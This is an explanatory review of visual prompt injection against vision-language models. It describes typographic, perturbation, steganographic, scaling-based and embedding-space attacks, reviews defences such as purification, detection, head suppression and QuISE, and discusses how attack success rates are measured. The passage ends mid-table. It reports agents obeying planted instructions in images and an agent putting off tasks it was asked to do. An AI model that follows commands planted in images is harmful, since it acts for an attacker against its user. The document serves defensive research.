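# How well defences work against four kinds of visual injection: the evidence and its gaps

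## What are the four kinds of visual injection, and where can a defence act?

A vision-language model (VLM) takes images and text and produces text or actions. Companies use VLMs to read receipts, forms, screenshots and scanned letters, many of which come from people outside the company's control. Visual injection is an attack in which such an outsider supplies an image that changes what the model does for its user. It is a form of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants commands in material that a language model will read. Nagaraja, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based Prompt Injection*, distinguish direct injection, where the attacker writes into the model's prompt, from indirect injection, where the commands arrive in outside content such as a web page. A doctored image from an outsider is indirect injection.

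An invoice makes a convenient example. A clerk receives a scanned invoice from a supplier, gives it to an assistant built on a VLM, and asks for the total due. The assistant can also call tools, meaning functions outside the model that send an email, say, or schedule a payment. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, who study commands planted in page images, write this situation as a function. Slightly simplified, it is

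y = M(S, Q, D)

where M is the model, S the developer's standing instructions, Q the clerk's question, D the supplier's document and y the response. The attacker controls D and nothing else. The document may supply evidence for the answer, such as the total or the date, but it has no authority to change the question.

### From the scanned page to an answer

Software often shrinks an image before the model processes it, so the clerk and the model may be looking at different images. *Coordinates and bounding boxes*, a page of Anthropic's documentation for its Claude models, gives the example of an A4 scan of 1075 × 1520 pixels. Claude covers an image with blocks of 28 × 28 pixels and counts each block as one visual token, the unit in which the model takes in images. The scan would need 39 × 55 = 2,145 blocks, but models on the standard tier accept at most 1,568. The software therefore scales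 the page down to 924 × 1307 pixels and pads the height to 1316, which gives 33 × 47 = 1,551 blocks. Models from Claude 4.7 onwards accept up to 4,784 blocks and would take the same scan at full size, according to Anthropic's *Vision*, which also warns that resizing can make text less legible. OpenAI, the maker of the GPT models, uses blocks of 32 × 32 pixels for many of its models, and its resizing rules differ from model to model.

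Researchers call these blocks patches. A VLM's vision encoder turns them into vectors (lists of numbers) that the language model can use. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes a common design in which the encoder flattens each patch into a list of pixel values, maps that list to a vector, and runs all the vectors through a transformer. In the transformer, each vector takes in information from the others, so the vector for the patch that holds the invoice total can also reflect the label beside it and the table around it.

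A projection step then fits these vectors to the language model. In Google's Gemma 3, according to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), an image of 896 × 896 pixels gives 4,096 patch vectors. Averaging over neighbouring patches reduces them to 256, and a linear map resizes each one to match the width of the language model's own vectors. Qwen3-VL, a family of open models, uses a small two-layer network that merges each 2 × 2 group of vectors into one visual token. The models also feed features from three levels of the encoder into the first three layers of the language model, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

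The language model receives one long sequence. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) notes that in the earlier Qwen 2.5 VL models, the patch vectors join the context just as word vectors do. The projection step doesn't mark which vectors came from an untrusted page. If the model gives the clerk's question priority over the supplier's text, that must come from training or from the instructions around the image.

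The language model then produces its output one token at a time. The output may be a sentence with the total in it or a tool call, which is a structured string with a function name and arguments. The surrounding software executes the call.

Some recent models, including Gemma4-12B and Inkling, have no separate visual encoder (*SenseNova-U1.5*, 2026). Pixel patches go straight to the language model, and one transformer handles both images and text (*What Does the Visual Encoder Buy?*, 2026). Such a model still forms internal vectors for the invoice, but it has no encoder that a defender could harden separately.

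### Four ways to alter the invoice

Typographic injection places legible words in the image. The supplier might print a false statement, such as a wrong total beside the true one, or an instruction addressed to the assistant. To succeed, the attack needs the model to read the words and then either accept the statement as true or carry out the instruction. Liu and colleagues distinguish between reading an instruction and following it. An assistant that does not act on a printed command may have failed to read it, or may have read it and kept to the clerk's question. A defence can act at either step, by making small print illegible or by training the model to obey only the clerk.

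Perturbation injection needs no words. The supplier changes many pixels by small amounts, computed so that the model produces a chosen output. In their survey of the field, Jain, Arık and Thakur (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models*, state the attacker's problem as a search for the change δ to the image x that solves

minimise L(F(x + δ), y_target), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

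F is the whole model, L measures how far its output lies from the target output, and ε is the perturbation budget, usually the largest change permitted to any pixel value. If colour values run from 0 to 255, a budget of 4/255 lets each value change by at most 4. The invoice looks unchanged to the clerk, but the altered pixels push the model towards a target output such as a different account number.

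Steganographic injection hides a payload in an image so that people do not notice it. Some step between the file and the answer then has to recover the payload. *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (Trail of Bits, 2025) describes a case in which resizing does this. Trail of Bits, a security firm, made images that look harmless at full size but show text once software has shrunk them. Shrinking combines several old pixels into each new one, and some old pixels count for more than others, so altering those few can determine what the small image shows. The model can therefore receive an invoice with an extra line that the clerk did not see.

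Other hiding places have no such step. Anthropic and OpenAI both state that their models do not process an image's metadata, such as the date and camera details stored in the file. A payload there can reach the model only if another program passes it on. If the supplier sends a PDF, the file's text layer can also contain invisible text, a problem that *CrackedPDFs* (2026) addresses. This is injection through text, because a model that receives only an image of the page does not receive that layer.

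Embedding-space injection targets the encoder's output. The supplier optimises the invoice so that its internal vector (its embedding) matches that of something unrelated. CLIP, for example, is a widely used model with one encoder for images and another for text. It computes a vector for an image and one for each candidate caption, then picks the caption whose vector is most similar (Fu and Zhang, 2026, *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models*). If the clerk's firm sorted incoming pages this way, an invoice whose vector matched the caption "a signed approval" would go into the wrong pile, even though no word on the page mentioned approval. Jain and colleagues call attacks of this type adversarial illusions. In the notation above, the attacker brings E(x + δ) close to a target vector, where E is the encoder, and so needs access to the encoder but not to the language model behind it.

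### Where the classes overlap

The four names classify attacks by different properties. "Typographic" and "steganographic" describe how the image carries the message. "Embedding-space" describes what the attacker optimises. "Perturbation" partly describes both, since it implies small pixel changes and a chosen output as the goal.

One attack can therefore belong to several classes. Nagaraja and colleagues write instructions in colours so close to the background that people overlook them but the model still reads them. This is typographic injection because the model reads text, and steganographic injection because the text is hidden from people. The instructions in the Trail of Bits images are hidden before resizing and typographic after it. Embedding-space attacks usually work through small pixel changes. *Repeat-After-Me* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing method, CoTTA,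 that combines three of the classes. It draws an instruction as a picture, then computes an imperceptible perturbation that moves another image's internal representation towards that of the picture.

*Localize and Neutralize* (2026) divides attacks into two groups: those that rely on visible text or layout, and those that leave the image looking nearly identical to the original. This is simpler, but words that appear only after resizing don't clearly fit either group. Knowing which step an attack depends on is more useful for judging a defence than knowing its group. For example, an attack that depends on resizing fails if nobody resizes the image.

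### Injection, jailbreak and plain error

In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to produce content it should refuse. For example, a clerk might upload a doctored picture to extract instructions for writing malware. Chen and colleagues point out that an image used in a jailbreak, unlike one used in an injection, does not have to override an honest request, because the user has already supplied the malicious aim.

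The difference also matters for defence because many safeguards against jailbreaks look for harmful content. Lu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) observe in *ARGUS* that injected instructions are often harmless in meaning, such as a command to print an advertisement. A request to pay an invoice into a certain account is also ordinary in content, and is a problem only because an attacker made it.

An attacker may also want only a wrong answer, without choosing which one. Jain and colleagues call this an untargeted attack. A coffee stain over the total might cause the same kind of error by accident. Chen and colleagues do not count such errors as injection.

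It is less clear what counts as injection when the attacker chooses the model's wrong answer. Jain and colleagues group attacker-influenced descriptions with plain errors, as attacks on the model's integrity, and use "injection" only for attacks that override instructions. The broader definition of visual injection includes a false invoice total that the supplier chose, because an outsider has decided what the clerk is told. Neither definition covers poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data.

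### Where a defence can act

The earliest point at which a defence can act is the image itself. Purification means processing an image before the model sees it to remove an attack, for example by smoothing the image or reducing the number of colour levels. Fu and Zhang also include methods that clean the encoder's vectors instead of the pixels. Purification is suited to attacks that depend on fragile pixel patterns, and less suited to large printed words, because a filter that leaves the invoice readable will probably leave those words readable too.

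A defence can also act at the resizing step. Trail of Bits recommends limiting the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and showing the user a preview of the image the model receives. Anthropic documents a setting that rejects oversized images with an error. The setting is meant to keep pixel coordinates accurate, but it would also prevent the resizing that a scaling attack relies on, at least for images the clerk uploads directly. It does not apply to PDF pages, which Anthropic's servers turn into images at sizes the user does not control.

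A second family of defences uses optical character recognition (OCR) software to extract the words on the invoice, then filters them for anything that resembles a command to the assistant. The filter has to allow for the commands in legitimate invoices ("pay within 30 days"), and it can't detect an attack that contains no words.

Detection flags a suspicious image without trying to repair it. Jain and colleagues cite feature squeezing, which runs a model on the original image and a coarsened copy, then flags the image if the two predictions differ greatly. They also describe a defence that first checks whether an image fits the application's specification, which here would mean checking whether the upload looks like an invoice. Detection also includes steganalysis, which uses statistical or learned methods to find hidden data.

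Warning prompts change the text around the image but not the image itself. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, for instance, the system prompt tells the model to treat the outside source as untrusted. *Render Before Reading* (2026) lists two other prompt-level defences: spotlighting, which marks off untrusted content, and sandwiching, which repeats the user's task after that content.

Training changes the model. Adversarial training uses attacked inputs to teach the model to resist them, and developers can apply it to different parts of the model. FARE, a method Fu and Zhang review, trains the image encoder so that the vector it gives a perturbed image stays close to the one the original encoder gave the clean image. Other training teaches the language model to disregard planted instructions, so it can still perceive them but is less likely to follow them. Fu and Zhang also describe an intermediate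 approach, test-time adaptation, which leaves the original training alone and adjusts a small set of parameters for each incoming image.

It is also possible to intervene on activations, the numbers inside the model while it runs. Lu and colleagues fed a model inputs with planted instructions, once completed with the answer to the user's request and once with the answer the attacker wanted, and recorded the activations at each layer. They then trained a simple linear classifier to tell the two cases apart. The classifier's weights give a direction v that points away from obeying the attacker, and during generation the defence replaces the activation a at a chosen layer with

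a + α · v

where α sets the strength of the push. The complete ARGUS system refines the choice of direction, switches the steering on only when a detector reports an injection, and checks the output afterwards. Because the intervention concerns which instruction the model follows, it does not depend on how the instruction got into the image, provided that the detector notices it.

The last family of defences limits what the agent may do. Trail of Bits argues that text inside an image should never be able to trigger a sensitive tool call without the user's explicit confirmation. An assistant with no payment tool cannot pay the wrong account even if every earlier defence fails, but it can still report a false total that the clerk then pays.

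### What the attacker knows

How hard a defence is to beat depends on the attacker's access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can calculate how each pixel affects the output. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. Jain and colleagues add a grey-box attacker, who knows only one component of the model, typically a published vision encoder. A supplier whose customer uses a commercial model would normally be a black-box attacker, but could open an account with the same service and test invoices there.

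An attack transfers when it is built on one model and succeeds against another. A supplier without the target's weights can still attack it by optimising an image on an open model and hoping that the image works on the closed one.

An attacker's access to the model is separate from their knowledge of the defence. In a defence-oblivious test, researchers build the attack against the undefended model and then switch the defence on. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows about the defence and designs around it, or keeps trying attacks against it until one gets through. For example, a supplier might learn that the clerk's firm filters text with OCR and look for wording that the filter passes. That is an adaptive attack, even though the supplier has no access to the model's weights.

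## What does it mean to say that a defence works?

Researchers usually summarise a defence by its effect on the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. ASRs from different teams may not be comparable, because teams can count different outcomes as success and allow different numbers of attempts. Suppose one team finds that smoothing the image brings the ASR down to 5%, and another finds that a warning prompt brings it down to 20%. The first team may have counted only invoices that made the assistant send money, with one attempt per invoice, while the second counted any wrong answer and allowed fifty attempts.

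Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken such comparisons to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the old one. Their two conditions for a valid comparison were written for jailbreaks but apply equally to injection. The two rates must refer to comparable quantities, and each must measure its quantity accurately. *PACE* (2026), which presents a defence for tool-using agents, keeps results from different benchmarks separate because the benchmarks define success differently.

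### From a changed answer to a completed payment

Studies of attacks on VLMs count at least five different events as success. The table orders them by how much of the outcome the attacker has to control.

| Event counted as success | Example |
|---|---|
| A changed answer | The assistant describes the invoice differently, in any respect |
| A wrong label | A sorting program files the invoice under "signed approval" |
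| Refused content | The assistant writes malware that it would normally refuse to write |
| A chosen phrase | The reply contains the account number the attacker picked |
| An exact tool call | The assistant schedules a payment to that account, for the right amount |

This order does not go by harm, because a false total that the clerk pays can do more damage than a tool call that sends a harmless email.

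A changed answer is the easiest effect for an attacker to produce, but it need not serve the attacker's purpose. A wrong label is a more specific effect. *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking* (2024) describes the classic case, in which a sticker with an unrelated word on it makes CLIP misclassify the object underneath. The list of labels is often short, so a model can pick the attacker's chosen label by chance. If it guesses among ten labels, it will do so one time in ten.

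Jailbreak studies usually measure whether models refuse harmful requests, and a good result on this measure may not carry over to injection. The measure also depends on the requests being harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published set of 160 "harmful" requests included one for tips on using dating apps. The original study had reported that models complied with 31% to 52% of the set without a jailbreak.

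Early work on goal hijacking defined success as printing a target phrase, and the Repeat-After-Me attack of Chen and colleagues also specifies the exact response the model should give. Even under this definition, which model looks safer can depend on the command. Liu and colleagues planted commands in page images that told the model either to add a marker after its answer or to replace the answer with a fixed phrase. Qwen3-VL-8B added the marker in 5% of cases and replaced the answer in 78%, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite added the marker in 47% and replaced the answer in 0.2%.

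For tool calls, software can check the result directly. AgentDojo, a benchmark for tool-using agents, compares the final state of a simulated environment with the attacker's goal. *AgentArmor* (2025) points out that this check counts an attack as failed if the agent forwards the victim's emails but misspells the attacker's address. Such an agent has obeyed the attacker, so a strict criterion can make a defence look better than it is. *Render Before Reading* therefore adds a relaxed count that includes attempted calls with wrong details. It also reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 carried out none of the attacks under the default system prompt, but this result was misleading because the model often put off vaguely specified financial tasks altogether. The researchers switched to a prompt that told the agent to act without asking for clarification.

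An attack on an agent can also stop partway. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, record whether a web agent reaches the attacker's page (diversion), interacts with it (engagement), and completes the harmful action (compromise). In their test of SnapGuard, a detector that inspects screenshots, fixed attacks on an agent that works from screenshots alone caused diversion 77% of the time, engagement 0% and compromise 24%. Compromise could exceed engagement because some attacks started a download directly, with no page to interact with. In *ANGLER* (2026), another benchmark for web agents, pop-ups got agents to interact in some way 52.4% of the time but achieved the attacker's goal only 17.1% of the time.

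### VisInject: one attack scored in two ways

The gap can be far wider for perturbation injection. VisInject, a dataset that Liu and Lao released in 2026, contains 6,615 pairs of answers, one about a clean picture and one about an altered copy. Liu and Lao combined two published methods. One optimises an image to make several models emit a chosen phrase, and the other turns that image into faint noise, which they added to ordinary pictures with a perturbation budget of 16/255. They used seven pictures and seven phrases, including a web address and a request for a card number. They put 15 ordinary questions about each picture to small open VLMs (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen2-VL-2B, DeepSeek-VL-1.3B and BLIP-2). The test included no defence.

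Their first score, influence, measures how much the answer changed. A program compared the two answers as strings of characters and counted a pair as disturbed if their similarity fell below 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack disturbed 66.4% of pairs by this measure. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model acting as judge, found a substantial or complete change in only 46.6%, because some of the altered answers were mostly rewordings.

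The second score, injection, measures whether the attacker's phrase appeared in the model's response. The judge found it verbatim or nearly so in 2 pairs (0.030%), both involving the same web address and the same screenshot of computer code. In another 17 pairs it found something of the same kind, such as "account number" in place of "card number", and in 31 it found only fragments of the theme. In total, 50 pairs (0.756%) contained some trace of the target. The same attack therefore has a success rate of 66% or less than 1%, depending on which event one counts.

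Liu and Lao checked the judge against another model, Claude Opus 4.7, rather than people. The two models labelled 100 random pairs, plus 10 known injections for the second score. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.77 for injection and 0.50 for influence. Two models can make the same mistakes, so this is weaker support than agreement with human readers would be. DeepSeek also missed two-thirds of the cases that Claude labelled as the same kind of content, and a third of the fragments. It had no false positives by Claude's labels, which suggests that 0.756% is an undercount, though twice that rate would still be below 2%.

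Judge errors matter most when success is rare. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected ASR as

expected ASR = TPR · α + FPR · (1 − α)

where α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a defence stops every attack, α is zero and the expected ASR equals FPR. A judge that errs on 1% of failures would then report a higher rate than the whole injection rate in VisInject. The errors can also differ between models, so Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's accuracy separately for each one.

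BLIP-2 accounts for 2,205 of the pairs, and its answers did not change in any of them, even though the attack was optimised partly on BLIP-2. Liu and Lao suggest that BLIP-2's design may filter out the noise, since it compresses each image into 32 vectors before passing it to the language model. They also suggest that their second method may have removed whatever would have affected BLIP-2, but they did not run the experiment that could separate these explanations. However, they mention in their appendix that BLIP-2 repeated the question back for both clean and altered pictures. Its unchanged answers are therefore poor evidence of robustness, because they give no sign that it used the picture. With BLIP-2 excluded, the attack disturbed about 99.5% of pairs and left some trace of the target in 1.1%.

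The set of pictures is also small, with three photographs and four screenshots or scans. A scanned bill had the highest injection rate, 1.4%, and a screenshot of a chat had a rate of zero. One bill and one chat are too few to tell whether documents like the clerk's invoice are easier targets.

### Relative reduction

Researchers often express the benefit of a defence as a relative reduction:

relative reduction = 1 − (defended ASR ÷ undefended ASR)

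A defence that lowers the ASR from 80% to 20% has a relative reduction of 75%. Relative reduction makes it easier to compare tests with different starting points, but it does not show the starting point. *Development and Piloting of a Web-Based Tool*, on teaching people to interpret treatment effects, gives a medical example of the same problem, in which one treatment lowers a risk from 10% to 5% and another lowers a risk from 2% to 1%. Both are relative reductions of 50%, but the first treatment spares five people in a hundred and the second spares one. Patients and health professionals both find relative figures more convincing than absolute ones.

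To defend against commands in text documents, Liu and colleagues converted the text into page images before the model read it. For the command to add a marker, this lowered the attack success rate (ASR) from 77.95% to 0 on GPT-5-nano and from 2.46% to 0 on Haiku 5.5. The relative reduction is 100% for both models, although the attack rarely succeeded on Haiku even without the defence.

A low undefended rate also makes the relative reduction unstable. If someone tested a filter on VisInject and counted only verbatim injections, there would be only two successes to prevent. Stopping one would give a reduction of 50% and stopping both 100%, and either could happen by chance.

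Ranking systems by relative reduction can give the opposite order from ranking them by the ASR that remains. Anthropic reports that improved safeguards for its browser agent cut the ASR from 13.8% to 1.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 8.0% to 1.4% with Claude Opus 4.5. The relative reduction is larger for Sonnet (86% against 83%), but attacks on Opus still succeed less often.

### What a small sample can show

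Suppose a defence stops all 100 attacks in a test. An attack with a true success rate of 3% would still fail 100 times in a row about one time in twenty, so the test can't rule out a rate of that size. The highest rate p that remains plausible at the usual 95% level solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of trials. For larger n the solution is close to 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend this rule to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication, provided that n is above 30. To bring the upper limit down to 1%, a test needs about 300 trials without a success, and to reach 0.1% it needs about 3,000.

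The textbook error bar extends 1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n) on either side of the observed rate r, so when r is zero its width is zero, which wrongly implies that the true rate is known exactly. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) recommends the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for small tests. *The Great Pretender* (2026), a study of jailbreaks, uses the Wilson interval because it stays valid near 0 and 1. For no successes in 100 trials, the Wilson interval's upper end is 3.7%. This is a little above 3% because the interval divides the 5% allowance for error between its two ends.

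Comparisons between defences need even larger samples. If 10 of 100 attacks succeed without a defence and 5 of 100 succeed with it, the relative reduction is 50%. But a difference this large could easily arise by chance. The Wilson intervals run from about 5.5% to 17.4% without the defence and from about 2.2% to 11.2% with it.

These formulas assume independent trials, but many tests reuse the same material. Zhang and colleagues' 540 runs per defence were three runs on each of 180 pages, and the 6,615 pairs in VisInject come from seven pictures. Such tests give less information than the same number of independent trials would. When attacks share a task, *PACE* estimates the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks instead of single attacks.

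A confidence interval does not cover attacks that the researchers did not try. By the rule of three, 6,000 failures in a row put the success rate below 0.05%, but only for further attempts of the same kind. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about prompt injection, says of a case with 6,000 failed attempts that someone with a more sophisticated approach might still get through.

### The number of attempts

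An attacker who can send several invoices needs only one to work. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Chouldechova and colleagues apply this to a published comparison of two jailbreaks, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The first score was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. A jailbreak that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts.

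Real attempts are rarely independent. VentureBeat reports figures from an Anthropic system card for an agent that operates a graphical interface. Without safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some targets must be much harder than others. With safeguards, the rate after 200 attempts was 57.1%.

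Some of the attacker's gain comes from having more attempts, and some from revising the attack between them. Liu and colleagues isolated the first effect by giving the attacker a fixed list of commands. When the attacker had one command, Qwen3-VL-8B added the attacker's marker 37 percentage points less often when the document was an image than when it was text. With eight commands, the difference was 3 points. *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a benchmark of injections in web pages, includes both effects. Its original injections succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model, while attackers who could revise them over up to 64 attempts succeeded on 31% to 95%.

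Success rates also depend on whether a study counts tasks or individual attempts. *BrowseSafe++* counts a task as lost if any of the 64 attempts succeeds. Anthropic's browser test gives the attacker 100 attempts per environment but reports the share of all attempts that succeed. A persistent attacker's chance of eventually succeeding against Opus 4.5 would therefore be higher than the reported 1.4%.

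### What a defence costs the user

An assistant that refuses to process any invoice has an attack success rate (ASR) of zero on invoices, but it is useless for processing them. *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) finds that evaluations often overestimate how well defences work or how well they preserve the model's usefulness, and argues for testing both.

The effect on clean performance depends on the task. When Liu and colleagues converted harmless documents into page images, Qwen3-VL-8B kept 99% of its score on the original questions, but its score on questions that required combining two pieces of evidence fell from 59 to 37 out of 100. A clerk would probably notice the loss when asking whether a total matches the order on another page, but might not when asking only for the total.

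False alarms are the corresponding drawback of a detector. Zhang and colleagues retrained a detector, WARD-2B, on their own attack pages, and the compromise rate fell from about 90% to zero. But the retrained version also flagged 39% of harmless pop-ups for one type of agent and 77% for the other, up from 1.1% for both. It seems to have learned to recognise pop-ups more than attacks. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) finds that defences for text use similar shortcuts, rejecting harmless inputs because of particular words, topics or positions in the prompt. A fair test therefore needs harmless inputs that resemble the attacks, such as invoices with ordinary payment terms.

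Even a low false-alarm rate can make most warnings false when attacks are rare. If 100 out of 100,000 invoices are malicious, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1.1% will flag about 1,100 harmless ones, and a clerk who finds that most warnings are wrong may stop reading them.

Delay is the time the defence adds to processing each image. Smoothing an image is quick, but a second model that inspects every page may take as long as the assistant and also costs money to run. *Clouding the Mirror* (2026), a study of injection against phishing detectors, measures this overhead alongside false alarms on 250 legitimate but little-known websites.

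### A checklist for reading the evidence

A result is easiest to interpret when the researchers report:

- the event they counted as success, and who or what judged it;
- the ASR with and without the defence, not only the relative reduction;
- the number of trials, and how many different images and tasks these covered;
- the number of attempts per target, and whether the ASR is a share of attempts or of targets;
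- the models they attacked, and whether the attacker knew about the defence;
- clean performance, including on harder tasks;
- false alarms on harmless inputs that resemble attacks;
- the added delay and cost.

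## Can defences stop a model from believing misleading words in an image?

A typographic attack can mislead a model without giving it instructions. The attacker puts false words in the picture, usually the wrong name on an object, and the model treats them as evidence of what the picture shows. *Not What You Asked For* (Iranmanesh and Liu, 2026) recounts a 2021 demonstration in which Goh and colleagues stuck a handwritten label on an object and CLIP classified the object as whatever was written on the label. The written word moves the image's vector closer to the vector of a caption containing that word.

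*Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) confirmed that VLMs have the same weakness. The largest set of real-world examples is *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025), with 1,162 images covering hundreds of objects and attack words. Across 99 models, misleading words lowered accuracy by 26 percentage points on average. Westerhoff and colleagues found that VLMs with a vulnerable vision encoder tend to be vulnerable too, but a larger language model behind the encoder reduces the vulnerability.

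A false word probably misleads a model only if it is a believable answer. Cheng, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Typographic Visual Prompts Injection Threats in Cross-Modality Generation Models*, printed words such as "sorry" on photographs and asked VLMs about the objects in them. The word alone had little effect, but an instruction to output it often worked.

The first defences were built for CLIP and required training. PAINT (2022) fine-tuned the model and then blended the old and new weights. Another method from 2022 learned a projection that separates written from visual content, and Defense-Prefix (2023) learned an extra token to place before each class name.

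### Dyslexify: switching off the heads that read

*Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) defends CLIP by disabling the parts of the image encoder that pass on written words, which requires no retraining. Besides the patch vectors, the encoder has a vector called the class token, which represents the whole image after the last layer. Information reaches the class token through attention heads, small units in each layer that copy information between vectors.

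To see where written words enter the class token, Hufe and colleagues printed wrong labels on photographs and trained a simple linear classifier at each layer to name the printed word. The classifiers did poorly in the early layers. Their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer. The researchers then scored every head on 10,000 photographs with text added along the bottom edge:

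T = Σ (attention to text patches ÷ attention to all patches)

Attention here is the weight a head gives to each patch when it updates the class token, and the sum runs over the photographs.

The procedure switches heads off one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring head, and measures accuracy on clean and attacked images. It keeps a head on if switching it off doesn't improve accuracy on attacked images. It stops when switching off the next head would bring the total loss of clean accuracy to one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It switched off 8 of 144 heads in the smallest of the five CLIP models tested, and 10.1% of heads in the second smallest, the highest share among the five.

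On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 images with a misleading word on a Post-it note, the five models named the right object 50% to 61% of the time without Dyslexify and 62% to 73% of the time with it. On a set of 180 Post-it images, accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 photographs rose or fell by less than one point, and the largest loss on any clean set was 1.7 points, on aircraft types.

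The defended models are much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues tested whether models could pick the word shown in a picture from a list of candidates. The defence lowered the smallest model's accuracy from 55.5% to 25.0% and the largest model's from 74.8% to 54.5%. The researchers conclude that the defended models are unsuitable for work that benefits from reading text.

Dyslexify is better suited to diagnosing skin lesions, since the diagnosis depends on how the skin looks. On one melanoma dataset, misleading words lowered the accuracy of a medical version of CLIP from 84.1% to 62.1%, and Dyslexify restored it to 81.4%. On another dataset, HAM10k, the attack lowered accuracy from 35.7% to 19.5%, and Dyslexify raised it only to 24.4%.

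At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues also tested a simpler method, which uses OCR software to locate the text in each image and a strong blur to make it illegible. On photographs with printed labels, it beat Dyslexify for all five models, by between 2 and 11 points, and accuracy on clean images stayed within 0.3 points of the original. The method has to process every image, while Dyslexify adds no work once the attention heads are switched off. However, the labels were in ordinary typefaces such as Arial, and OCR may be worse at locating handwriting on a crumpled note.

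None of these tests used attacks adapted to the defence. Hufe and colleagues argue that an adaptive test is not feasible, because an attacker cannot use gradients to optimise a choice of words. But an attacker can adapt without gradients, by trying many words, sizes and positions against the defended model and keeping whatever works.

### Does the method carry over from CLIP to full VLMs?

Dyslexify protects only the class token. Many VLMs pass the patch vectors to the language model, and those vectors still encode the written words. Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that this may limit its benefit.

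In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) find the attention heads that read text without using labelled images. For each head, they pick random directions in its output space and calculate which image patches push the output in each direction. A head scores high if those patches mostly contain text, and the method suppresses heads whose scores are unusually high for their layer. Finding the heads takes under a minute on one graphics processor. Across five CLIP models, average accuracy on RTA-100 rose from 55% to 72%. Dyslexify reached 67% when it used the same small sample of images.

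Liu, Ye and colleagues then applied the method to the vision encoders of seven VLMs from the Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma3 families, and tested them on multiple-choice questions about objects in images with misleading text. Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 70.1% to 71.7%, and InternVL3.5-14B from 53.07% to 53.08%. No model gained more than 1.8 points overall. The researchers call these gains substantial, but they are at most about a tenth of the gains in CLIP. The comparison isn't exact, because many VLMs have no class token and the researchers had to adapt the method. They used the first patch vector instead to find the heads, and set the heads' whole output to zero. A better adaptation might achieve more.

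*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026), from the same group, tries to reduce the accuracy lost on clean images. Its method measures how strongly each reading head responds to text-free images and later suppresses the head only when its response is unusually strong. On the largest CLIP model, the loss on clean images shrank from 2.9 points to 0.4. Average accuracy on RTA-100 fell slightly, from 69.9% to 67.7%. Because the trigger responds to writing in general, a genuine invoice would probably set it off as readily as a false label. Both studies used fixed sets of attack images, so neither tested an attacker who adapts to the defence.

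### QuISE: replacing the words and asking again

In *QuISE*, Lu, Yin and Huang (2026) edit the image and leave the model unchanged, so their defence also works on closed models. They first altered the misleading words in 600 attacked images and asked two VLMs the same questions. Average accuracy was 89% on the clean originals and 57% on the unaltered attacked images. Changing how the words looked, for example with a mild blur, a rotation or another font, raised accuracy only to 65%, while changing or removing their content raised it to 87%.

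Blurring an image therefore helps when it makes the words unreadable, as in the test by Hufe and colleagues, but does little when it only makes them less sharp. *Reading Between the Pixels* (2026), which studied harmful requests written in images, likewise found that heavily degrading the image cut attack success by 34% to 96%. It also linked attack success to the distance between the embeddings of the text and the image.

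For each image and question, QuISE proceeds as follows:

1. The VLM answers the question from the original image.
2. The VLM lists the text it can read, and OCR software supplies the position of each piece.
3. The VLM selects the pieces that might influence its answer.
4. For each selected piece, the VLM approves two replacement texts that have nothing to do with the question or the picture.
5. Editing software produces two new images, one with each set of replacements, and the VLM answers the question again for both.
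6. If the two new answers are valid and agree, QuISE returns that answer. Otherwise it returns the answer from step 1.

If a photograph shows a cat labelled "goose", both edited versions should produce the answer "cat". If the task is to read a street sign, the edited versions should produce different or unusable answers, so the original answer stands.

Lu, Yin and Huang measure the result with two rates:

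recovery rate = errors corrected ÷ errors caused by the attack

harm rate = correct answers spoiled ÷ correct answers given under attack

The evaluation covers four VLMs and three benchmarks: SCAM, which has a synthetic and a photographed version; SceneTAP, which places false text where it looks natural in the scene; and SELF, in which a VLM writes the misleading text. Counting the two SCAM versions separately, each model is tested in four attack settings, with 8,558 attacked images in total. An error counts as caused by the attack if the model answered correctly on the clean image and wrongly on the attacked one.

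| Model | Accuracy under attack | With QuISE | Recovery rate | Harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.8% | 78.0% | 73.9% | 0.8% |
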